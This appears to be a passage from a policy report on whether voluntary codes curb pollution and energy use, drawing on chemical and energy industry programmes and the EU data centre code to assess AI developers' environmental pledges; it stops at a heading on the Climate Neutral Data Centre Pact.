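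The political scientists Potoski and Prakash use the example of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management introduced in 1996. Setting up the required system and having an outsider audit it cost between $25,000 and more than $100,000 per facility, so a firm with ten facilities could spend a million dollars before it had reduced any pollution. In return, the firm could advertise its certification. One plant manager reported flying an ISO 14001 flag on the factory's flagpole. Another thought that suppliers noticed certification but doubted that consumers did. The nine American regulators they consulted all took certification as a sign of some commitment, and Ford was requiring its suppliers to obtain it.

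If AI is similar, a code will matter mainly to regulators and large business customers, because individual chatbot users are unlikely to check which pledges a developer has signed.

Potoski and Prakash point out that if every company joins a club, membership does little to distinguish any of them. This weakens the club account for the ten companies, because the badge is worth most to the first few signatories, which lose only 13 or 15 by signing, and least to the tenth, which loses 31. A company that stays out alone is conspicuous, though, and the stigma may push it to sign. That stigma ought to be strong in AI, where a handful of companies are household names, but it was not enough to get the large American companies to sign the Antalya pledge at its launch.

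### What an expensive promise reveals

Signing a code is informative only if a dirty company would find the code too expensive to meet. Suppose that meeting it costs a clean developer 10 and a dirty one 50, and that customers will pay signatories an extra 30. Only the clean developer signs, so customers can trust the signature. If nobody checks compliance, the dirty developer can also sign, do nothing and collect the 30, until customers realize that signing means nothing and stop paying extra.

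Environmental claims need checking more than most, because buyers can't verify them even after using the product. Economists call products with such hidden qualities credence goods. A user can judge whether a chatbot's answer was helpful but can't tell how much electricity it took. Cavaliere (2000), in *Overcompliance and Voluntary Agreements*, modelled a firm that makes green products to build a reputation with consumers, and concluded that the firm also needs an explicit agreement, because only an agreement sets up the monitoring. By this standard, signing the Antalya pledge reveals very little, since a developer with the dirtiest power in the industry could sign as easily as one with the cleanest.

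A signal can also be meant for the government. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, Denicolò (2008) describes a company that cleans up early because it wants a law. The government in this model would like to regulate if clean technology is cheap, but only the companies know the cost. When the most efficient company adopts the technology voluntarily, the government infers that the cost is low and makes everybody adopt it. The law then hurts the company's rival more than the company itself.

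The leader's gain from a law can be large. In one example, two firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Clean technology costs the leader nothing extra, but for each unit it costs the rival a quarter of the highest price any buyer would pay. By the model's formulas, a law raises the leader's profit by 56% and cuts the rival's by 75%. If the technology costs each firm a further eighth of that highest price per unit, a law still raises the leader's profit by 27%, but going clean alone before the law cuts it by 44%. The risk of that loss makes going clean early a believable signal that the technology is cheap. But a leader that cares enough about future profits may accept the loss even when the technology is expensive, and so mislead the government into a law that does more harm than good.

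Denicolò's real-world example is Arco, an oil company that supported California's strict new petrol rules of 1992 while the industry association fought them. A company's response to a bill often shows whether it signed a code to pre-empt a law or to bring one about. It will oppose the bill in the first case and may lobby for it in the second. A developer with unusually efficient chips or a large stock of clean-power contracts could have the second motive.

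### Savings that would have happened anyway

Some clean-up pays for itself. In *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, Lyon lists this among the possible reasons for the surge in corporate environmental activity, since pollution may be a symptom of general waste in production, so that cutting one cuts the other. Such a company doesn't need threats or public recognition to clean up. It will sign a code happily, but the code will have achieved nothing, because the company would have made the savings anyway.

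Potoski and Prakash treat whatever a firm would do for its own private benefit as the baseline, and credit a programme only with what it adds. This test, called additionality, is hard to meet in AI because the energy used per task is falling at least tenfold a year. A developer that promised to halve its energy per text query in two years would be promising much less than it already expects to achieve.

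Suppose that, in the ten-company example, the measures that cost each signatory 40 also save it 40, and that it would have taken them without the code. Signing then adds no cost, so all ten companies sign. The chance of a law drops from 60% to 10%, but the code doesn't reduce emissions. Companies have the most reason to offer this kind of code, even though it leaves anyone who wanted the law worse off.

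However, companies do overlook savings, and a code that makes a developer measure its electricity use for the first time might lead it to find some. Those savings would count as additional. Large developers seem less likely than the average factory to overlook savings, though, because computing is one of their main costs and they employ many people to reduce it.

### How well the models fit AI

**A code is easier to sustain among a few large companies.** If a full code still lowers the chance of a law by 50 percentage points but has three signatories instead of ten, each signature accounts for almost 17 points. A lone defector then saves 19, compared with 31 when there are ten companies and 11 when there are two. A few large companies can also watch one another closely, and the White House needed only seven signatures to launch its pledge. But companies would still be tempted to defect. Without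 any other reward, a company would sign alone only if it accounted for more than about 53% of the code's effect on the chance of a law. If all the others had already signed, it would join them only if its share was above 72%.

Small and medium-sized firms tend to free-ride on agreements made through trade associations, according to a 1997 European Environment Agency survey that Dawson and Segerson quote. The agency thought this might have little effect on environmental results but could still put the whole agreement at risk.

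Lyon and Maxwell assume that a voluntary cut is an investment the industry cannot undo, so campaigners in their model can safely stop pressing for regulation once it is made. This assumption fits AI poorly, because a developer can keep its promise and still emit more as it grows. Campaigners who foresee this have no reason to stop, so pre-empting regulation should require commitments that remain effective as the developer grows, such as a ceiling on total emissions or a long contract for new clean power.

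Growth also makes it valuable to delay a law, because one that slowed the building of data centres would hurt a developer most during a boom. A code that postponed such a law by two years might be worth its cost even if the law then passed unchanged. The ten-company example omits this motive because its law either passes or doesn't, so it probably understates what some companies would pay.

The models assume that all the companies face the same threat of legislation, but a pledge signed by Alibaba, a Chinese company, can do little to prevent a law in Virginia. A law that binds only one country's developers also costs them more, because they lose business to foreign competitors, and this gives them a stronger reason to avoid it. But governments may be less willing to pass such a law for the same reason. If the cost of a law rose from 100 to 150 while its probability fell from 60% to 20%, the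 expected cost of waiting would fall from 60 to 30, and even joint signing would again not pay.

Suppose signatories cut the energy used per task by 40% but spend half of the saved energy on more computing. Their total electricity use then falls by only 20%. In the pre-emption model, campaigners respond to the 20% because they care about actual pollution. Customers looking at a badge may well respond to the 40% instead. The extra computing also earns revenue, which makes the promise cheaper to keep. A developer therefore has good commercial reasons to prefer a promise about efficiency to one about total use.

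### Is the code better than the law it replaces?

The main welfare objection is that a code can lead to smaller pollution cuts. In the example above, suppose each unit of money spent cuts one unit of pollution. The expected cut per company is then 60 units without a code and 46 if all ten companies sign. Each company saves 14 units of money by cutting 14 fewer units of pollution.

Defenders of codes can answer that the first cuts are usually the cheapest. Under Lyon and Maxwell's assumption about costs, spending 40% of what the law would cost achieves about 63% of its cut. With the 10% chance that a law still delivers the rest, the expected cut is 67% of the law's, compared with 60% without a code. The code comes out ahead whenever that spending achieves more than about 56% of the law's cut. That's plausible when the law is blunt and companies choose their own methods, but not when they spend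 the money on things they had already planned.

A code can also start sooner. In the earlier case of one unit of money for one unit of cut each year, if the law takes three years to come into force and the code begins at once, the code delivers 442 units per company over ten years, while waiting for the law delivers 420. The law's total overtakes the code's between the eleventh and twelfth years. A head start therefore matters a lot for servers, which companies replace every few years, and less for the siting of data centres and power stations that will run for decades.

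It is less clear than supporters suggest that a code is also cheaper for society. Each signatory can save money by choosing its own cheapest method. But in Dawson and Segerson's two-firm case, the firm that participates makes all the cuts, including the expensive last units, while the other makes none. Before subtracting tax payments, the two firms together earn $184 under the code and $192 under the tax, for the same environmental result. Both firms still prefer the code because they avoid the tax.

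Theorists have not settled whether voluntary agreements leave society better off. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models a legislature that industry and green groups both lobby, and finds that an agreement always emerges, improves welfare and is more efficient than a legal limit on pollution. *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* (Hansen, 1997) uses a different family of models and could not rule out agreements that raise companies' costs and leave society worse off. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) argues that programmes in which a government offers publicity and technical help may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition makes a tax impossible. In that case, it is fairer to compare the code with having no policy than with a good law.

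The government's response after companies clean up on their own may matter most. In *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate* (Fleckinger and Glachant, 2010), a company acts first, and the more it has done, the less hard the regulator pushes for a law. If legislation is the regulator's only tool, early action improves welfare, because the regulator reduces its effort only to the extent that there is less left to gain. If the regulator negotiates an agreement instead, early action reduces welfare, because it weakens the threat of a law before bargaining starts and lets the company promise less. Segerson and Miceli (1998) could not have found this effect in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, because they took the chance of a law as fixed.

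The European Union could take either route, since it has a draft voluntary agreement on data centres and a plan to propose binding minimum standards. By Fleckinger and Glachant's reasoning, a code that AI companies wrote for themselves would do good if the Commission went straight to binding standards, but could do harm if it negotiated a voluntary agreement. This result depends on an assumption about what the regulator can influence. When the two economists let the regulator affect how strict a law would be, but not its chance of passing, early action by the company made no difference to welfare.

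## Did self-regulation work in the chemical and energy industries?

In economic theory, a voluntary code can reduce pollution, change nothing or make matters worse. The American chemical industry offers the best evidence of which happens in practice. Since 1987, larger US factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory, whether or not their owners have joined a voluntary programme. Researchers can therefore compare companies that joined with those that did not. Few codes allow this comparison, because usually only the signatories publish anything. Energy programmes are more similar to what AI developers would sign, but there is less evidence on them.

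### Responsible Care and the problem of who joins

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to accept.

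The code listed more than 100 management practices but didn't specify how much a company had to cut its pollution. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that a company could satisfy the clause calling for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so.

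King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. To add up emissions of different chemicals, the researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the typical level for its size and line of business.

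The chemical industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and its biggest companies had adopted Responsible Care. These facts alone don't show that the code worked, because companies outside the association were improving too. The industry as a whole improved faster after 1990 than before, but members improved no faster than they had before the code existed.

Comparing members with non-members removes the influence of anything that affected the whole industry equally, such as better equipment, but it doesn't remove selection bias, which arises when the companies that choose to join differ from those that don't. King and Lenox found that members tended to be larger and better known than other chemical companies, and dirtier than others of the same size in the same business. Dirty companies may improve quickly without any code because they have not yet made the cheap and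 easy cuts in pollution, in which case a simple comparison would make the code look more effective than it was. Or they may improve slowly because their plants are unusually hard to clean up, which would make the code look less effective than it was.

King and Lenox tried to solve the problem in two ways. When they adjusted for size, sector and starting level of pollution, members still improved more slowly than non-members. When they adjusted for all lasting differences between companies, so that the result depended on what happened when a company joined or left, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left in those years, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers were cautious about concluding that Responsible Care did harm, but were more confident that it had not helped.

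In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons a company might join Responsible Care that were unrelated to the plant being studied. For example, if local politicians pressed Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow would have more to gain from joining. Its Louisiana plant would then also come under the code, even without any local pressure there. If plants like the one in Louisiana then become cleaner than similar plants outside the code, membership is probably the reason. The method assumes that a cleaner process developed in New Jersey wouldn't spread to Louisiana without the code, which is debatable for a company with one engineering department.

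Across 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, the two economists found no reduction in toxic air pollution per employee. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. In the version they published in 2013, they used a larger sample and found that membership raised a plant's total toxic pollution by 15.9%, enough to cancel three to four years of the industry's usual progress. The gap between the two versions is a good reason not to rely on the exact number, but neither shows a reduction.

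King and Lenox argue that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because membership works like insurance. A member accused of environmental damage can point to the code as evidence that it followed accepted practice, and outsiders find it harder to pick out the worst companies when all members carry the same label. With less outside pressure, a company can relax its efforts to cut pollution.

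Responsible Care did much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method on 2,963 plants and found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. When they instead matched each member's plant with a similar plant outside the code, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants. Even this smaller reduction saved an estimated $180 million a year.

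The same code, with its self-assessment and unused threat of expulsion, thus seems to have prevented accidents without reducing routine emissions. A likely reason is that accidents are widely publicized and hurt other companies as well as the one that has the accident. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that the harm one chemical company's accident did to others grew after a major industry crisis and shrank once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. Members therefore had reason to help one another avoid accidents. An AI developer's electricity use is more like routine emissions, since it continues every day and no single event draws attention to it.

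### What outside audits added

Critics had long said that Responsible Care needed independent checks, and the association eventually agreed. From 2005 it required every member to pass an audit by an accredited outside firm, with first audits due by the end of 2007 and renewal every three years. The change created a useful experiment because it imposed the new rules on members that had joined under the old ones.

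*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) uses data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare how emissions changed at members' plants and at other chemical plants after the audits began. On average, the audits made no detectable difference. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covers 1,136 plants and finds no detectable effect on accidents either.

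The audits covered management systems. Auditors checked that a company had procedures for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but the rules set no emissions level for plants to meet. A company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass. The audits may also have had little left to improve, because most of what the code originally asked for had become compulsory for all companies. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an earlier draft, reports that laws and regulations covered 75% of the code's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988.

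ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, also relies on outside audits of management systems, but with better results. Vidovic and colleagues single out Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) as the most systematic studies. Using different methods, both found that certified facilities cut their emissions more than uncertified ones, even though the public never sees the audit reports. King and others (2005), however, found that certification showed a facility was working on its management system but was not correlated with reductions in emissions. Russo (2009) found that early adopters had lower emissions, and that emissions fell further the longer a facility stayed certified.

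The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, because the association modelled its audits on ISO 14001. The difference may lie in who was audited. Facilities chose ISO 14001 individually, and their managers may have been keen to improve in ways that statistical adjustments don't fully capture. The chemical association imposed audits on all its members, including reluctant ones. If so, studies of ISO 14001 overstate an audit's effect on an average company. Alternatively, ISO 14001 may have introduced a management system at facilities that had none, while chemical companies had been running similar systems for 15 years. An AI code that required only an audited management system would probably resemble the chemical case, since the largest operators already employ staff to manage their energy use.

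### The 33/50 programme: a goal met early

In 1991 EPA wrote to thousands of American companies asking them to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, mercury and lead. The 33/50 programme was named after its national goals of cutting releases from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies could set their own targets or none at all, and faced no penalty for dropping out. EPA rewarded participants with publicity, such as a certificate of appreciation for joining. It promised them no relief from inspections, describing participation as "enforcement neutral" (quoted in Innes and Sam, 2008).

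Nearly 1,300 companies joined the programme. They were only 13% of those eligible but accounted for over 60% of the releases. According to EPA (1999), the country reached the 50% goal in 1994, a year early. Participants cut their releases by 64% between 1988 and 1995, while non-participants cut theirs by 40%, but the programme did not necessarily cause all of that 24-percentage-point difference.

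The baseline year is the first reason for doubt. As the National Academies observe, any cut that a company made between 1988 and 1990, for whatever reason, counted towards the goals. By the end of 1991, the year of the first invitations, releases were already 32% below the 1988 level, so the country had almost met the 1992 goal before many companies had time to do anything new. Separating the years before, during and after the programme gives a different picture from the headline figures. These are average annual falls, calculated from EPA's totals:

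| | Before (1988–90) | During (1990–95) | After (1995–96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10.8% | 14.6% | 10.4% |
| Non-participants | 3.6% | 8.5% | 11.0% |

Participants were already cutting their releases much faster than non-participants before the programme started. Both groups sped up during the programme, and the gap between them narrowed slightly. If participants had kept their earlier lead, their releases would have fallen from 743 million pounds in 1990 to about 323 million in 1995. They actually fell to 338 million, so by this estimate the programme did not reduce releases any further.

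That calculation is rough and could understate the programme's effect. It projects a trend forward from only two years, and without the programme, participants might have slowed down once they had made the easy cuts. But two of the 17 chemicals damage the ozone layer, and companies had to phase them out anyway under an international treaty, the Montreal Protocol. EPA replies that releases of the other chemicals also fell by 50% between 1988 and 1995, which answers the objection about the treaty but not the one about earlier trends.

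Economists have argued about 33/50 ever since. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical companies and, after correcting for selection bias, found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in releases between 1991 and 1993. Joining also reduced the companies' current return on investment but raised investors' expectations of long-run profit. The lower current return suggests that at least some companies did more than sign up.

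Vidovic and Khanna (2007), in *Can voluntary pollution prevention programs fulfill their promises?*, studied 19 groups of manufacturing industries and attributed the fall in releases between 1991 and 1995 to a trend independent of the programme. Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, report that the earlier result disappears in the 2007 study once the analysis accounts for cuts made before the programme and for changes common to all companies in a given year. A 2006 study by Gamper-Rabindran left out the two ozone-depleting chemicals and found that the programme significantly reduced releases in some industries but not in others. It also raised the possibility that companies had cut their reported releases by sending more waste to be recycled, which the programme's totals did not count.

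But Innes and Sam allowed for differences between years and industries and still found a significant reduction, both during the programme and in the three years after it ended. These studies disagree partly because they cover different industries and chemicals, and partly because they count all of a company's facilities as participants if the company made a pledge. Bi and Khanna matched company names to plants and found that participating companies owned 5,832 eligible facilities, of which only 1,033 had signed up. If the other 4,799 made no extra reductions, counting them as participants would understate the programme's effect.

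Bi and Khanna's draft found that releases from facilities that had signed up fell at an annual rate 35% higher than releases from other facilities. If the other facilities were cutting by 10% a year, for instance, those that had signed up were cutting by 13.5%. The effect extended to chemicals that the ozone treaty did not cover. A later version, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), also found that participants cut releases faster and that the effect was weaker in company-level data.

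Better data did not settle whether the programme worked. Vidovic and Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, also used facility-level records, but looked only at facilities owned by participating companies. They compared those that had signed up with those that had not. Among 2,034 facilities, signing up made no difference. The test is demanding, but unfair in one respect. If a company kept its promise by making cuts at plants that had not signed up individually, the programme would have worked, but the comparison would not have shown it.

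The 33/50 program probably sped up cuts at some facilities, but by much less than 24 percentage points. Researchers can tell only because the law required non-participants to report too. If an AI code collected data only from its signatories, researchers could not calculate the bottom row of the table above.

### Electric utilities and early joiners

In the mid-1990s the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set up the Climate Challenge, in which utilities voluntarily pledged to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Each utility chose its own pledge and faced no penalty for missing it. *Voluntary Behavior by Electric Utilities* (Welch, Mazur and Bretschneider, 2000) found that joining had no effect on carbon dioxide emissions. If anything, the utilities that the study's model predicted would pledge the largest cuts reduced their emissions less than the others.

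Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, found that this average combined two kinds of member. Utilities that joined at the start tended to make real reductions, and they faced more political pressure in their home states. Those that joined later were more likely to take part in name only, free-riding on the reputation that early joiners had built for the programme.

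Bi and Khanna also found that facilities that joined 33/50 in 1991 made the largest cuts, while those that joined later did not differ significantly from non-participants. Companies already making cuts had the most reason to join quickly and claim the credit, so this doesn't prove that joining early causes a company to try harder. But it suggests that outsiders may learn the least from the latest signatories to a pledge such as Antalya.

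### Agreements backed by an energy tax

Some European governments gave companies a financial reason to keep their promises. Denmark introduced a tax on industry's carbon dioxide emissions in 1996 and refunded almost all of it to energy-intensive companies that signed an efficiency agreement. Signatories had to undergo a verified energy audit and, within three years, carry out every measure that would pay for itself quickly enough. A company that failed to do so had to repay the whole refund. In *Resources* (2007), Morgenstern and Pizer, who reviewed programmes in the United States, Europe and Japan, put the resulting savings at between 2% and 8%, but warn that the upper figure comes from a study of only a few companies.

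Britain's Climate Change Agreements began in 2001 with 48 industry associations. They covered about 12,000 sites, almost all of those eligible, and nearly 44% of British industry's emissions. Participants beat their targets comfortably in the first two years, but the market for emission permits suggests that the targets were easy. A company that missed its target could buy permits from one that had done better, so demanding targets should have produced many buyers and a high price. Instead, the price stayed low and few permits changed hands. Morgenstern and Pizer concluded that the agreements had only a modest effect beyond what companies would have done anyway.

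*The Impact of a Carbon Tax on Manufacturing* (Martin, de Preux and Wagner, 2014) compared plants that had an agreement under the British scheme and paid only a fifth of the energy tax with plants that paid all of it. Because the two groups differed in other ways, the study relied on eligibility rules that depended on pollution regulation, not on a plant's own efforts to save energy. Plants that paid the full tax reduced their electricity use and their energy use per unit of output substantially more. They had no significant loss of jobs or revenue and were not significantly more likely to close.

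This comparison shows that the efficiency targets did not make up for the tax discount. The government gave up revenue and got smaller energy savings. The comparison can't show whether the agreements were better than no policy, because every plant faced at least part of the tax. Industry usually argued that the discount protected competitiveness, but plants that paid the full tax had no measurable job losses. This weakens the argument, at least for the plants studied and at that level of tax.

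Across the energy programmes in their review, Morgenstern and Pizer found effects of between zero and 10%, typically around 5%. They think 5% is roughly the most such programmes can achieve, but they do not consider it trivial. Larger rewards barely increased the effect on each participant but attracted many more participants. If each participant saves 5%, expanding a programme from a fifth of an industry's energy use to nearly all of it raises the total saving from 1% to nearly 5%.

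Data centres' electricity use is growing so fast that a saving of this size would be easy to overlook. Under the IEA's April projection, a code that cut their use in 2030 by 5% would save almost 48 TWh, but they would still use 86% more than in 2025. However, the older programmes dealt mostly with mature factories, and a fast-growing industry may have more room to change because so much of its equipment is new.

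### Threats, audits, penalties and targets

| Programme | Outside threat | Monitoring | Penalty | Target | Effect on participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | Public anger after Bhopal, fear of stricter law | Self-assessment | Expulsion, never used | No set amount | No cut in pollution, possibly an increase; fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Law already covered most of the code | Outside audit of management systems | Loss of membership | No set amount | No detectable change from the audits |
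| 33/50 | Coming rules on the same chemicals | Public register required by law | None | National goal; companies set their own | Disputed, probably some reduction |
| Climate Challenge | Political pressure in some states | Reports to the government | None | Chosen by each utility | None on average; early joiners did better |
| ISO 14001 | None in particular | Outside audit of management systems | Loss of certificate | Chosen by each company | Lower emissions in the two most systematic studies |
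| Danish agreements | Full carbon tax | Verified energy audits | Repayment of the tax refund | All measures with a short enough payback | 2% to 8% |
| UK Climate Change Agreements | Full energy tax | Results checked against targets | Loss of the tax discount | Negotiated, apparently easy | Modest; smaller savings than under the full tax |

Financial penalties are most closely associated with strong results, at least among energy programmes. Morgenstern and Pizer found the strongest effects in the British and Danish agreements and in a plan run by Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, whose members feared a tax or a cap on emissions. They found the weakest effects in Climate Wise, an American programme with few incentives, and in a declaration by German industry. But the best and worst programmes differed by only a few percentage points. Japan's economy also slowed, so it is hard to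 tell how much of the country's result came from the plan.

The 33/50 programme does not fit this pattern. It had no penalty, yet it had by far the largest effect in Morgenstern and Pizer's review, as much as 28%. Even if later studies are right that the effect was smaller, the type of pollution may matter as much as the programme's design. Toxic chemicals harm people near the plant, who can complain, and factories can often capture the chemicals before they escape. Cutting emissions from energy mostly means using less energy, which companies already have a reason to do because they pay for it. AI developers and operators also pay for their electricity, so they have the same reason to use less.

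Outside audits have a mixed record. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* reports Andrew King's view that effective programmes combine clear, impartial checks on compliance with pressure from campaigners or a threat of government regulation. This is plausible, and King and Lenox cite the example of the nuclear industry's peer inspections, which a regulator backed. But the Responsible Care audits were also impartial and seem to have changed nothing, so what auditors measure probably matters more than who they are.

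Weak targets may explain some of the disappointing results. Darnall and Sides combined nine studies published between 1999 and 2007. Darnall told EPOnline's *Study* (2008) that companies outside a programme sometimes set themselves stronger goals than the programme required. The cases in the table can't confirm this explanation, because none had a demanding numerical target that outsiders imposed on each company.

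The effect of a threatened law is the hardest to measure. The threat usually applies to participants and non-participants alike, so both may clean up, and a comparison between them then shows no difference even if the threat worked very well. That may have happened in the chemical industry, where companies outside Responsible Care began improving faster after 1990. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped by drawing attention to the companies that had not joined. If so, studies that compare members with non-members understate the code's effect on the industry as a whole.

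Seven cases are also too few to separate the effects of four features that tend to occur together. The Danish and British agreements had a tax, a penalty and official monitoring, so either the threat of the full tax or the checks could have produced the savings. No programme in the table combined a strict target for each company, outside checks on actual emissions and an automatic penalty, so there is no direct evidence of how much such a code would achieve or how many companies would sign it.

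## What did earlier voluntary agreements in the digital sector achieve?

Researchers could test the chemical industry's promises because American law required companies outside the code to report their pollution too. European data centres had no comparable register. Europe had been running a voluntary code for data centres for well over a decade when Kamiya and Bertoldi (2024), in *Energy Consumption in Data Centres and Broadband Communication Networks in the EU*, still found no official statistics on the centres' electricity use. They had to estimate the EU total for 2022, which they put at between 45 and 65 TWh.

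The evidence is therefore weaker than for chemicals, but the agreements are closer to what AI developers would sign, because many of them cover data centres, where AI models run. Others cover set-top boxes, games consoles and printers, and show what can happen when almost a whole market signs.

### The EU code of conduct for data centres

The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), has run the European Code of Conduct for Data Centre Energy Efficiency since 2008. The Commission already had voluntary codes that set minimum efficiency levels for participants' products, such as power supplies and broadband equipment. *Trends in data centre energy consumption under the European Code of Conduct* (Bertoldi, Avgerinou and Castellazzi, 2017) reports that officials decided a minimum level would not work for data centres, because the buildings differ too much and a company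 may control only the building or only the servers. Companies are instead asked to measure their energy use and adopt a list of good practices.

The Joint Research Centre's *European Code of Conduct on Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2023), a guide for applicants, requires a company that wants to join the code to audit its energy use, submit an action plan, and provide at least one month of meter readings from each operating data centre. Participants then collect data every month and report once a year. Those that don't report or don't carry out their plans lose their participant status.

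The list contains dozens of practices, each scored from 1 to 5, and the JRC updates it every year. Some practices are compulsory for all participants, some apply only to new or refurbished buildings, and others are optional (Brocklehurst, 2024, *Policy development on energy efficiency of data centres*). No participant has to reach a particular PUE.

A company can join at "corporate" level by enrolling more than 40% of its servers or floor space, so it can advertise its membership while leaving out its worst buildings. The rules on shared control are a more useful model for AI. A company that controls only part of a data centre can join if it promotes the practices it can't carry out itself to whoever can. A landlord has to encourage tenants to choose efficient servers, and a tenant has to ask its landlord to improve the cooling. An AI developer that rents computing could make the same promise,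 although its provider could refuse its requests.

Few companies joined at first. Around 2010, Silicon UK found 28 participants listed on the code's website, along with 101 endorsers, organisations that promise to promote the code. It also reported a survey by Sentrum, a data-centre company, which found that only 15% of large British organisations had adopted the code and that 87% of those that had signed admitted they were not following its recommendations. One of the code's defenders pointed out that Sentrum had not joined it either. Another defender, Zahl Limbuwala, who chaired a British professional group on data centres, argued that counting signatories was the wrong measure because operators and governments as far away as Japan and Singapore were using the practices without signing. If so, the code did more good than one would expect from its membership, but its effect is also harder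 to measure because companies outside it were following it too.

By the end of 2016, companies had applied to join the code on behalf of 325 data centres. In September 2023 it had 168 participating organisations, many of them with several sites. The Joint Research Centre's *Participants* list includes five Google data centres, one of Facebook's and 35 run by Equinix, a large colocation company.

That was still a small part of the market. The sites in the 2017 analysis used about 3.7 TWh of electricity a year. Bertoldi and colleagues quote estimates of 48 to roughly 100 TWh for all European data centres, so participants accounted for between 4% and 8% of the total.

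### Why the falling PUE does not show that the code worked

Bertoldi and colleagues calculated the average PUE of the data centres that entered the programme each year:

| Year of entry | Newcomers' average PUE | Change from the year before | Number of newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 1.86 | – | 33 |
| 2010 | 1.96 | +0.10 | 19 |
| 2011 | 1.73 | −0.23 | 58 |
| 2012 | 1.90 | +0.17 | 41 |
| 2013 | 1.78 | −0.12 | 54 |
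| 2014 | 1.86 | +0.08 | 27 |
| 2015 | 1.72 | −0.14 | 24 |
| 2016 | 1.64 | −0.08 | 30 |

They described this as a clear decline and concluded that it "confirms that voluntary approaches could be effective". The figures can't support that conclusion, because they come from companies' registration forms and each row describes a different group of buildings. If every data centre that joined in 2009 had stayed at 1.86, the table would look the same. It shows that data centres joining in 2016 were more efficient on arrival than those joining in 2009. The code could have caused some of that difference, since applicants have to adopt any compulsory practices they lack, but the difference can't be the result of years of membership.

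Data centres were also improving without the code. Bertoldi and colleagues cite worldwide surveys by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre advisory organisation, in which the average PUE fell from 1.89 in 2011 to 1.65 in 2013. This drop of 0.24 in two years is slightly larger than the 0.22 drop between the code's first and last groups of newcomers, who joined seven years apart. Operators had good reason to improve even without the code, because electricity prices were rising and cooling can take up to 40% of a data centre's energy.

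Another source they cite gives a European average of 2.53 for 2013, far above the 1.78 for that year's newcomers to the code. The participants therefore look excellent compared with one outside average and mediocre compared with the other. Even a reliable gap could reflect selection bias, because companies with efficient buildings have more reason to apply.

Location also matters. Participating sites in southern Europe averaged 2.00 and those in the Nordic countries 1.71, largely because Nordic sites can use cold outside air for some of their cooling. If more northern sites joined later, the average would fall even if no site saved energy.

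The data also had flaws. Many companies sent less than a year of readings, which the researchers scaled up to an annual figure, so a site that measured only in winter would look more efficient than it was. Of the 289 data centres in the sample, three reported a PUE below 1.0, which is impossible, and nine more sent incomplete or mismatched data. In *EU Code of Conduct for Data Centres* (2014), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE had already summarised a meeting at which stakeholders praised the code's technical content but thought its data gathering, policing and enforcement needed review.

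A better test would be to follow the same buildings from year to year and compare them with similar buildings outside the code. The JRC should be able to follow participants' buildings over time, because they report annually. Outsiders can't, because the JRC keeps each site's data confidential.

Later figures suggest that the rest of the market caught up with the participants, if it was ever behind. European Energy Innovation (2019) put participants' recent PUE at around 1.4. *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026) cites an average of 1.36 for data centres that reported under the EU's later mandatory scheme. Because the figures are several years apart, they don't show that participants did worse, but they are no evidence of a lasting lead either.

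The code's most lasting result is probably its list of practices. Under EU law, governments should now "encourage" larger data centres to take the list into account, as Commins and Irion explain in *Towards Planet Proof Computing* (2025). The EU's green-finance rules also refer to it. But the Uptime Institute (2024) found that the list had little or nothing on renewable energy, greenhouse gas emissions or water.

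### The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact

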